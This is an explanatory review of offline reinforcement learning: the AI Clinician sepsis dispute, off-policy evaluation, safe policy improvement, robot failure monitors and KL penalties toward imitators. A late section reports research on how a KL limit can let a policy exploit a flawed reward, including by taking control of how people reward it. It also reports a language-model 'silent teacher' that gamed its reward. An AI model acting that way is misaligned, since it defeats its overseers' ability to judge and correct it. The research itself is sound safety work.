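Picking the policy with the highest estimate out of many also tends to select one whose value has been overestimated. If 500 equally good policies have independent estimation errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest estimate will be about 15 points too high.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over these methods concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described a system for choosing doses in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018).

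They developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals:

1. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and grouped 48 measurements into 750 states.
2. Five dose levels for each treatment gave 25 possible actions.
3. Survival earned 100 and death −100, with $\gamma = 0.99$.
4. They estimated the transition probabilities, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times, and calculated the best policy for the resulting model.
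5. They repeated this for 500 models and used weighted importance sampling on held-out Boston patients to choose one. The winner had the highest 95% lower confidence bound.

In the test hospitals, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. The paper concluded that the AI's choices were on average reliably better, and reported that mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched the AI's. Imperial BRC (2018), a London research centre, quoted a senior author as saying the system had the lifetime experience of eight doctors, and said the next step was a trial in UK hospitals.

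A rough calculation gives a reason for caution about the AI's estimated score of 84.5. In the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died, which would give the doctors an undiscounted score of 67.2. Their estimated score of 56.9 is about 85% of that. If discounting reduced both policies' scores by the same proportion, a policy that saved everyone would score about 85, so the AI's score implies almost no deaths. Even if the patients weighted most heavily in the estimate had unusually short stays of four steps, the AI's score would imply a death rate of only 6%.

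### How many patients the estimate used

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the AI Clinician, had already examined this kind of evaluation in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). They used the same Boston database, defined 750 states and 25 actions, and held back 3,855 patients for testing. On average, only 25 of these patients had been treated as the learned policy recommended at every step. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

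Such a small group can also be unrepresentative. In one weighted estimate, the policy of never giving either treatment scored highest, because the only patients who matched it were those healthy enough to need neither. The model-based estimate was too high. It gave the learned policy about 70, but with the discount factor of 0.95, saving every patient would score only about 50 unless stays became much shorter. The doubly robust estimate also favoured the learned policy, but it included some of the model's overestimate.

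The AI Clinician's evaluation avoided zero weights by assuming that the policy would choose another action 1% of the time. If that 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other actions, one mismatch makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match on an equally common action would. Most patients would therefore still have almost no effect on the estimate.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, saw a warning sign in the original results, where giving no drugs outscored the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argued that a policy could go ungraded on difficult patients simply because it differed from the doctors' decisions. Their own version of the system did not recommend treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours.

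Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-drug score came from the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias explained the AI's score, since the AI recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They also objected that the critics had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

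The objection to the replication is fair, since one patient's treatment under another model is weak evidence about the original model. But knowing that the policy recommends more drugs overall doesn't tell us which patients dominated the estimate. The effective sample size would be more informative.

### Rare actions and unrecorded causes

Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors almost always treated these patients aggressively, and many died anyway, so minimal treatment, which was rarely tried, looked better.

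Komorowski and colleagues replied that the AI Clinician excluded rare choices. In 513 of its 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had taken the recommended action. This limits extrapolation, but in the other 237 states the figure was 5% or less. Five examples are also weak evidence about survival, because five survivors out of five are compatible with a death rate of up to 45%. A 5% threshold doesn't solve the matching problem either, since even if doctors agreed with the policy half the time, only about one patient in 8,000 would match it for 13 steps.

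The reply also reported that simulating the doctors' policy gave a mortality rate of 22.47%, close to the 22.5% observed among their patients. This tests the model where data are plentiful, but simulating the AI's policy relies on the model's predictions where there are fewer data.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warn that confounders can also distort these evaluations. Confounding undermines the finding that mortality was lowest when doctors followed the AI. In their 2018 study, Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of plot, of mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses, for a random policy and for one that never treats. In both plots, mortality was also lowest where the doses matched. Most recommended doses were small on the plot's scale, so a large gap usually meant that a patient had received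 a large dose, and patients given large doses were sicker to begin with.

How researchers summarise a patient also affects the resulting policy. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states and repeated the grouping from different random starts, the new policies agreed with the first policy on only 26% of treatment choices.

### An error in the order of events

Jeter and colleagues also criticised the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure could collapse and a vasopressor could restore it, but the summary would show normal pressure and the drug. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise with the available data.

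Shengpu Tang and colleagues have since found a related mistake across the field. According to Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026), many studies pair a treatment with a summary of the patient that is complete only at the end of the same time window. The policy then learns to choose a treatment from measurements that the treatment may already have changed. About 80% of the sepsis papers the team examined did this, including their own earlier work. In simulations, the mistake led to too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. Policies trained with the mistake left mortality unchanged, while corrected ones reduced it by 8–10%. Shifting the actions by one step fixes the mistake.

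No evaluator can reveal a mistake that is also in the test data. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* similarly concludes that standard retrospective tests miss the damage from forcing irregular treatment times into fixed intervals if the test data were processed the same way. Shorter intervals may help. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) got the best overall results with intervals of one or two hours.

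### The clinical evidence by late 2026

Claims that learned policies would save sepsis patients still rest on past records and simulations. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026) report that their policy scores higher than the doctors' policy on three evaluators, including 9.18 to 8.60 with weighted importance sampling and 18.42 to 17.76 with fitted Q evaluation. These two evaluators' scores for the doctors' policy differ by about 9 points, far more than the gap between the policies on either evaluator.

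The AI Clinician has entered hospitals only for limited tests. Its developers, in their 2019 reply, called it "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. The protocol for Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes an observational study in four UK intensive-care units to check that the software works reliably in real time. Duty doctors would not see its recommendations at this stage, according to the trial listing on MedPath. In a follow-up study listed by Veeva, doctors assess the system as it runs, but its 64 participants are far too few to detect a change in mortality.

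A narrower system has stronger retrospective evidence. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data on 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to learn a rule for when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor. Lesnick, summarising the results for doctors, reports that the rule would give vasopressin to 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it, and would start it at a lower dose of the first drug. After adjustment, patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital. *ABC'S of AI* questions the reward, which was −20 for a death and +1 for each reduction in the first drug's dose. Without discounting, 20 reductions would offset the penalty for a death.

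A randomised trial of 3,959 patients, published in October 2026, tested a related idea. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports that hospitals switched between recommending vasopressin at a low and a high dose of other vasopressors. Among the patients most likely to be affected, 68.0% received vasopressin under the low threshold and 42.7% under the high one. Mortality after 28 days was 31.8% and 33.0% respectively, which the researchers did not count as a reduction. The trial tested fixed thresholds, so it doesn't show that a rule adapted to each patient would fail, but it doesn't support the large benefit seen in the records.

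Research on starting vasopressors before patients have received all their fluids shows the same contrast. The review *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* reports that two large randomised trials found no survival benefit, while observational studies gave conflicting results. It attributes much of the conflict to differences in how sick the patients were.

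## Safeguards when no new data can be gathered

A hospital or factory that can't test a policy before using it may want some assurance that the policy is safe, and it has to decide what "safe" means. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) call the word overloaded in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. For a policy learned from a fixed dataset, "safe" could mean that the policy very probably does no worse than the expert, that it takes no unfamiliar action, or that it never breaks a stated rule.

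For the cart, let the rule be that it must never be wrecked. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | Average score | No worse than the expert? | Only familiar actions? | Never wrecks the cart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive exactly like the expert | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cross a bridge that holds 99% of the time | 8.9 | Yes | No | No |
| Refuse to start | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| Drift onto the verge in 10% of runs, then drive as if still on the road | 5.2 | No | Yes, judged by the action alone | No |

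In the last row, we assume that normal driving on the verge tips the cart over, which scores −20. Driving straight on at normal speed is the most familiar action in the record, but on the verge it causes the accident. If the rule instead requires the state and action to be familiar together, it rejects every action on the verge and so gives no guidance.

A practical familiarity check can miss unfamiliar states. In GEM, Wang and colleagues judge how typical an action is relative to the other candidates in the same state. They count a violation when the chosen action's typicality is more than two standard deviations below the candidates' average. At least one candidate is always at or above that average, so an action can pass the check however unfamiliar the state is.

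### Testing a candidate before it replaces the expert

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use the first meaning of safety. The user picks a minimum acceptable return $\rho_-$, such as the expert's average, and a tolerated error rate $\delta$. The algorithm must then satisfy

$$\Pr\left(\text{it returns a policy with } J(\pi) < \rho_-\right) \le \delta.$$

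It works as follows:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one promising candidate.
3. Use importance sampling on the test set to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's return, with confidence $1-\delta$.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least $\rho_-$. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and keep the old policy.

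The split matters because testing two candidates on the same data could double the error rate, and a search may consider thousands.

Take the driver who goes left 90% of the time for a score of 8 and right 10% of the time for a score of 10. The candidate always goes right, and $\rho_-$ is the driver's average of 8.2. Each recorded right turn has a weight of 10, so its weighted return is 100, while each left turn contributes 0. One of the paper's bounds uses a $t$-test:

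$$\bar X - t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}.$$

With $m = 80$ test runs, 8 of which turn right, the average is 10 but the 95% lower bound is 4.4, so the candidate fails. It would need about 750 test runs to pass, even though every recorded right turn scored 10.

A policy that always crosses the bridge fails the test no matter how many runs there are. Its estimated return is still 0, but Thomas and colleagues first rescale returns so that 0 is the worst possible score.

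In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the most cautious bound allowed an improvement after 900 runs of Mountain Car, a standard simulated task. A bootstrap bound, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, needed as few as 50 runs but is only approximately valid. A version of the algorithm that repeats the procedure as data accumulate wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, against an allowed 5%. However, the chance of at least one mistake can grow with each round. The paper gave an upper limit of $2\delta$ on this chance, where $\delta$ is the error rate allowed per round. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the limit to $k\delta$ for $k$ rounds, which is 50% after ten rounds at 5%.

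### Copying the expert where data are thin

The test accepts or rejects a whole policy. Laroche and colleagues instead decide separately for each state-action pair. Their method is called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, and the baseline is the policy that produced the data. (Here "bootstrapping" means falling back on that policy.) The user sets a count threshold $N_\wedge$. If the record contains fewer than $N_\wedge$ examples of a pair, the new policy must keep the baseline's probability for that action:

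$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \quad \text{whenever } N(s,a) < N_\wedge.$$

The remaining probability goes to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.

Suppose 60 of 100 drivers take a main road that scores 8, 37 take a side road that scores 9, and 3 take an old track that scores 10. With a threshold of 20 drivers, SPIBB keeps the track at 3% and sends the other 97% down the side road. The estimated average rises from 8.43 to 9.03 without relying more heavily on the track's score, which comes from only three drivers and may be luck. At the original fork, the expert never crosses the bridge, so SPIBB never does either.

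In a review of these methods, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, give a simple form of the guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, in every state,

$$V^{\pi_\beta}(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2L}{N_\wedge}}, \qquad L = |\mathcal S|\ln 2 + \ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}.$$

$V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return. For 50 states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.98$, $\delta = 0.05$ and rewards of at most 1, limiting the loss to 5 points requires a threshold of about 344 million examples. Scholl and colleagues also find in experiments that useful guarantees need huge amounts of data. *More for Less* (2023) tightens the analysis, and on a small grid its best method began to beat the baseline with about half as much data as SPIBB needed.

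A softer version of SPIBB allows larger departures from the baseline where the data are better, and it also came with a claimed guarantee. Scholl and colleagues show that the proof wrongly assumes that uncertainty hardly grows from one step to the next. If a state with 100 recorded visits leads equally often to 25 different states, each of those has only about four visits. The error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the visit count, so it becomes five times as large in one step. Scholl and colleagues also repair the method so that the guarantee holds.

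SPIBB also needs the baseline policy itself. A factory with an existing controller has it, but a record of human driving contains only the actions. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves bounds for a baseline estimated from the data, but there is no data for estimating what the driver would do on the road's verge. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, SPIBB can only return the expert's own policy.

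### When the world changes after the recording

Both guarantees assume stationarity, which means that an action in a given state will have the same distribution of results in future as it did in the record. If the side road floods after the recording ends, no test on the old runs will detect it.

Slow change can also mislead. Suppose a road's score falls by half a point a month, from 12.5 to 7 over a year of records. Its average of 9.75 is higher than the main road's 8, but next month it will score 6.5.

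In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) forecast this kind of trend. They estimate how a candidate policy would have done in each past run, fit a curve to these estimates over time, and calculate bounds on the candidate's future return. They do the same for the existing policy, because its future return is uncertain too. The candidate replaces the existing policy only if its lower bound is above the existing policy's upper bound.

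The method assumes that each policy's performance changes smoothly, so it does not cover a sudden flood or a broken sensor. Even small changes in the world can cause large changes in performance. With $\gamma = 0.98$ and rewards of at most 1, a change of 0.001 in the transition probabilities (the sum of the absolute differences) can move a policy's return by 2.45 points between one run and the next. The method also needs data in which every action has some chance of appearing in every state, which a consistent expert's record does not provide.

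### Raising an alarm while the policy runs

A cart already on the verge needs a safeguard that works during the run. A run-time monitor scores how unusual each step looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Conformal calibration is a common way to set that threshold. For example, the threshold can be the highest score seen across 19 successful runs of the policy. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 runs' peaks, so it has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same reasoning, and its guarantee also depends on the calibration and test runs coming from the same distribution.

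Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained failure monitors only on successful runs. The best scores averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so at 76% the miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to 48 percentage points. When the researchers crumpled the towel a robot had to fold and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, monitors using thresholds set under normal conditions sometimes flagged nearly every successful run. Recalibrating in the new conditions helped, but it required new runs.

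Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) report better results for surgical robots in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. They trained a model to recognise how the camera view normally changes after a given series of commands, and tested it on 80 successful and 320 failed runs of tasks such as picking up a needle. They set the thresholds using 19 successful runs per task.

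| Monitor | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Their method, camera on the robot's wrist | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| Their method, fixed camera | 0% | 53.8% |
| Best score from Xu and colleagues, wrist camera | 2.5% | 38.1% |
| Disagreement among three policies | 2.5% | 67.8% |
| General vision-language model, wrist camera | 16.2% | 82.2% |

The method detected 18 of 20 insecure needle grasps with the wrist camera and none with the fixed camera. With the wrist camera, it missed 3 of the 230 failures that the researchers staged, but 11 of the 90 that arose naturally.

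### Why a detector also needs failures

The two cameras had similar false-alarm rates but very different miss rates. Successful runs can't reveal the difference in miss rates because they show only how high the scores go when nothing is wrong. For example, a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, even though it misses every failure.

Measuring how often a monitor misses failures therefore requires failed runs. If a monitor catches all 59 failures in a test, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 5% of similar failures. An expert's record may contain no failures. It also contains no runs by the learned policy, and Xu, Huang and their colleagues used such runs for calibration. Held-out demonstrations are an imperfect substitute. In the surgical study, their typical scores were somewhat higher than those of the policy's own successful runs,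 so a threshold based on them would probably miss more failures.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use failed runs to limit both kinds of error. Their monitor reads the internal activity of a large robot model and tries to predict a failure before it happens. They look for a threshold $h$ that satisfies, with 90% confidence,

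$$\text{false-alarm rate}(h) \le \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \text{share of failures caught in time}(h) \ge \beta.$$

If no threshold qualifies, the method gives none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the target. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every experiment where it gave a threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of those experiments and the detection limit in 57% to 90%. A standard threshold set from successes alone met its false-alarm target on new tasks in at most 21% of experiments.

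The monitor itself performs worse in unfamiliar conditions. Averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, it caught 47.6% of failures in time on familiar real-robot tasks and 25.8% on new ones. Random alarms would catch about 20%.

Knowing a monitor's detection and false-alarm rates also helps an operator judge how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and has a 5% false-alarm rate. If one run in five fails, 82% of its alarms are real. If one run in a hundred fails, only 15% are real, and the operator may start to ignore them.

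### Stopping, or handing over to a person

An alarm helps only if something safer can take over. The simplest fallback is a fixed controller that stops the cart. The policy that drifts onto the verge in 10% of runs scores 5.2 on average. If a monitor has the surgical study's wrist-camera error rates, always raises the alarm in time, and stops the cart for a score of 0, the average rises to 6.9, which is still below the expert's 8.

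Stopping isn't safe everywhere, since a cart that halts halfway across a weak bridge is still in danger. The surgical monitor also took an average of 0.98 seconds to raise the alarm after a failure began. At 5 metres a second, the cart would travel about 5 metres in that time, and further while a person worked out what was wrong.

Podolinsky and colleagues suggest matching the response to the risk. Their monitor also predicts the type of failure, and an operator could stop, retry or hand over control depending on the most dangerous of the three most likely types. They show a few examples in which a pause and a correction rescued a run, but they did not systematically test how often this works. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (Yoon and Seo, 2026) instead uses detection to trigger further learning, so the policy no longer relies only on its fixed dataset.

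### Staying close to an imitator

Developers often limit a reward-seeking policy by keeping it close to a model that imitates people. Language models are the best-known case. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\text{actions})}{\beta(\text{actions})}\right],$$

where $\beta$ is the imitator and the actions are those of a whole run. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the imitator gives an action zero probability, a policy that ever takes it has an infinite divergence, which appears to be a strong safeguard.

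Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this safeguard is much weaker when the imitator is learned. The cart's expert never crosses the bridge, but 100 runs aren't enough to rule out crossing, so an imitator trained on them might give it a probability of 1%. A policy that always crosses then has a divergence of only $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, from the imitator, although its divergence from the expert is infinite. Even a limit of 1 nat would allow crossing in about 36% of runs.

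More data about the fork would lower the 1%. New situations are harder, because the imitator has no examples of what the expert would do in them. Suppose it has never snowed on the route, and compare two hypotheses about the expert:

- The expert always drives in the recorded way.
- The expert drives in the recorded way until it snows, then does whatever earns the most reward.

Both hypotheses fit the record equally well. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it. If the snow clause adds 20 bits, the hypothesis containing it keeps about a millionth of the other's weight. A policy that follows that hypothesis after the first snowfall diverges from the imitator by at most about 14 nats, however long the policy runs.

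The penalty stays low because "maximise reward" is a short instruction. More training data raises the penalty only by making simple new events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. A low penalty is dangerous if the reward is flawed and the policy is capable enough to exploit the flaw, for example by taking control of how people reward it.

Total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse, because a limit of 0.1 would let the cart cross the bridge in up to about 10% of runs even if the imitator copied the expert perfectly.

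### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, then a nearly state-of-the-art open language model. One copy played a student, and the trained policy played a teacher that earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

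When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty reply counted as neutral, earning a reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its allowance on the first few silences, and continuing the pattern used very little more. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total allowance, so a small average divergence per token can be misleading. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time.

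A limit of 10 nats can permit behaviour that the imitator produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers respond with repeated silence less often than that. If so, the policy was further from real teachers than from the imitator. Their guess is plausible, but they did not measure it. The experiment shows that a policy can turn an imitator towards simple behaviour that people rarely show. The theorem also requires the highest-reward behaviour to be generally simple, which the experiment does not show, and its proof assumes an ideal imitator that no real one matches.

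### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy changes the imitator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had developed one that asks for help in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the expert and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

$$\nu_\alpha(a) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha} \nu(a).$$

These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose three hypotheses put the probability that the expert takes the bridge at the fork at 0, 1% and 2%. The imitator then never takes the bridge, takes the main road 98% of the time, and asks for help the other 2%. If the set contains the true description of the expert, any policy within a given KL limit of this imitator is also within that limit of the expert.

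If people answer the imitator's requests for help, its probability of asking falls towards zero. But when the car is on the verge of the road, one hypothesis may predict gentle steering and another sharp steering. Both actions then get zero probability, so the imitator always asks for help, and if nobody can answer, it can only decline to act.

Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build this imitator exactly. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend using one where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

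## What new interaction adds

An imitator that asks for help is useful only if someone answers, and the answer is information that the original record doesn't contain. The cart can also get new information by trying things. No analysis of the 100 recorded runs can show whether the bridge holds, but driving across it once produces a score. If the bridge always holds or always fails, that score shows which. If it holds only some of the time, the cart needs 164 crossings without a collapse, as calculated earlier, to be 95% confident that crossing beats the main road.

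Choosing its own actions also protects the learner from confounding. In the windy corridor, a learner that always moves forward will soon find that it succeeds about 60% of the time, not the 100% it would infer from the record.

New information can come from the expert, from the world or from a simulator, and each source answers different questions.

| New information | On the verge | At the bridge |
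|---|---|---|
| The expert's label for a state the learner reached | How the expert would steer back | Only that the expert would take the main road |
| The outcome of the learner's own action | Whether its steering worked | Whether the bridge held this time |
| A simulated outcome | Whether the steering works in the simulator | Whether the simulated bridge holds |

Labeling takes the expert's time, and trying actions in the real world can wreck a cart. A simulator avoids both problems, but if it is built only from the 100 runs, it has no data about the bridge, so its predictions there are still guesses.

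### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects expert labels where the clone needs them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works as follows:

1. Train a first clone on the expert's demonstrations.
2. In round $t$, drive with a mixture of the expert $\pi^*$ and the current clone $\hat\pi_t$. The expert chooses each action with probability $\beta_t$, which usually shrinks towards zero over the rounds.
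3. Ask the expert what it would have done in every state visited, whichever of the two was driving.
4. Add these labels to the data from all earlier rounds, train a new clone on everything, and return to step 2.

*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the mixture and the retraining step as

$$\pi_t = \beta_t\pi^* + (1-\beta_t)\hat\pi_t, \qquad \hat\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_\pi \sum_{s \in \mathcal{D}_t} \ell(\pi(s), \pi^*(s)),$$

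where $\mathcal{D}_t$ contains every state visited so far and $\ell$ penalises disagreement with the expert.

If the first clone drifts onto the verge in 5 of 100 runs, the second round's data contain five examples of what the expert would do there. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a racing game, with a human expert, and on *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert.

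How much the labels help depends on how costly a mistake is once the expert takes over again. The recoverability parameter $\mu$ measures the worst case:

$$\mu = \max_{s,a}\left[Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)\right]_+.$$

The subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. The constant $\mu$ is the largest loss of reward that one wrong action can cause if the expert chooses every action after it.

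Suppose the trained policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the steps in its own runs. Each disagreement costs at most $\mu$, so the expected loss over $H$ steps is at most $\mu H\epsilon$. With $n$ labelled runs and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes a deterministic expert, DAgger can bring $\epsilon$ down to order $\log|\Pi|/n$. This gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \mu H\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

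where $\lesssim$ ignores constants. If every step is worth one point and the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of one point, then $\mu = 1$ and the bound grows in proportion to $H$. If one mistake can wreck the cart at the start, $\mu = H$, and the bound is quadratic again.

### When labels give no improvement

Cloning with log loss achieves a bound of order $H\log|\Pi|/n$ when the policy uses the same parameters at every step, so DAgger's linear bound, once seen as a clear advantage, is better only if $\mu$ is below 1. Foster and colleagues prove that a better analysis of DAgger would not change this. They use the same two-state example that showed cloning's linear rate to be the best possible. In that example $\mu = 1$, and the limit of order $H/n$ applies even to a method that can question the expert during its own runs and knows how the world responds to each action. Expert labels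 also bring no general improvement when the expert is stochastic.

They also identify cases where interaction helps. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, cloning's loss can grow as $H^2$ while DAgger's grows as $\mu H$. Interaction also helps when the expert's behaviour is hard to copy but mistakes are easy to correct. For example, an expert might leave a huge car park by one of many exits, chosen by a complicated habit, and then turn onto the right road. A clone that copies the habit poorly will reach exits that aren't in the recorded data, so it will have no example of which way to turn there. With DAgger, the learner can take any exit and ask the expert which way to turn. If the rule for turning is simple, a few answers are enough to learn it.

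In the last example, one state would reveal which candidate policy is the expert's, but the expert never visits it. A learner that deliberately goes there can identify the expert's policy almost immediately. DAgger gains nothing because it queries the expert in the states it happens to reach and doesn't look for informative ones.

The result that labels don't help also assumes that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy and that the learner can match the expert's actions exactly. A robot arm with continuous actions may satisfy neither condition. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that cloning errors can then grow exponentially, so labels on the learner's own states may help robots more than the log-loss theory suggests.

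### Why performance can drop when online learning begins

In offline-to-online training, a policy first learns from recorded data and then continues learning from the outcomes of its own actions. Its performance often falls at the start of this second stage before it rises, and sometimes it doesn't recover.

Pessimistic value estimates can cause the drop. Suppose the main road scores 8 and a side road scores 5, but offline training has estimated them at 3 and 1. If the policy tries the side road before new data have corrected the main road's estimate, the side road's estimate rises to 5, above the main road's 3, and the side road looks like the better choice. CalQL, a 2023 version of CQL, reduces this risk by not pushing estimates below the value of a reference policy. Overestimates cause a different kind of drop, because the policy has to try the overrated actions to learn that they are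 bad.

The policy can also forget what it learned in pretraining. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how online training can erase pretrained skills before the policy has learned from rewards how to recover them. It cites a 2022 system that collapsed after some initial progress when its developers removed a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

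Such penalties need a stable target. Many methods keep a cloning term during online training, which works while the old data are available. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studied training without the old data, where the cloning term copies the agent's own recent behaviour. The agent then tries a narrower range of actions, and the next round of copying narrows the range further. Freezing the pretrained model of the expert's behaviour, while continuing value learning, substantially improved three methods across seven groups of simulated tasks.

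A network trained offline may have become hard to train further, but a new network can preserve its behaviour. REFIT, the method in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trains a fresh network to copy the offline policy, then continues training that network online. On a HalfCheetah dataset, REFIT scored 46.3, while a version that froze parts of the original network during offline training and unfroze them later scored 14.7.

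### Choosing what to fine-tune

The right amount of pessimism may not be clear until the policy is running. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies that put different weights on a model's predicted reward and on its certainty. The most pessimistic policy did best when the online task was the same as in the data, and the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and rewards had changed. The paper's method, HiP3, therefore keeps a pool of policies and learns during use which one to follow in each state. This is a practical compromise in the debate over conservatism, but it still requires a willingness to let the optimistic policies act.

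*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) considers how to divide a limited number of new steps among policies that may improve at different rates. The choice isn't obvious even in a small example with three attempts, where only the best result counts. A safe option gives 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. A risky option gives 3 with probability 0.1, 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The risky option has the lower average, but it is the better first choice because there will probably still be time to get the 1 from the safe option.

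The method trains 16 policies offline with different algorithms and settings. Each round of online training uses 4,000 steps to improve one policy and 1,000 to test it. The method then fits a straight line to that policy's recent scores and extends it to forecast later scores. It picks the policy whose forecast falls least short of the best score so far, relative to the forecast's uncertainty.

The table averages results over 23 simulated datasets with a budget of one million new steps. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches the best policy that fine-tuning any of the 16 could have produced.

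| Use of the online budget | Average score |
|---|---|
| Use a randomly chosen offline policy, with no fine-tuning | 16.3 |
| Use the offline policy with the highest estimated value, with no fine-tuning | 28.6 |
| Fine-tune one randomly chosen policy | 64.3 |
| Divide the budget equally among all 16 | 63.1 |
| Choose actively | 82.3 |

In the mazes, the offline policies did worse on average than random actions, but a few rounds of fine-tuning could improve them greatly. Active choice was weakest on Swimmer and Ant, two simulated robots, because their policies could train for a long time before showing any progress. The method selects which policy to improve rather than which action to test, so it would not send a cart across the bridge as a test.

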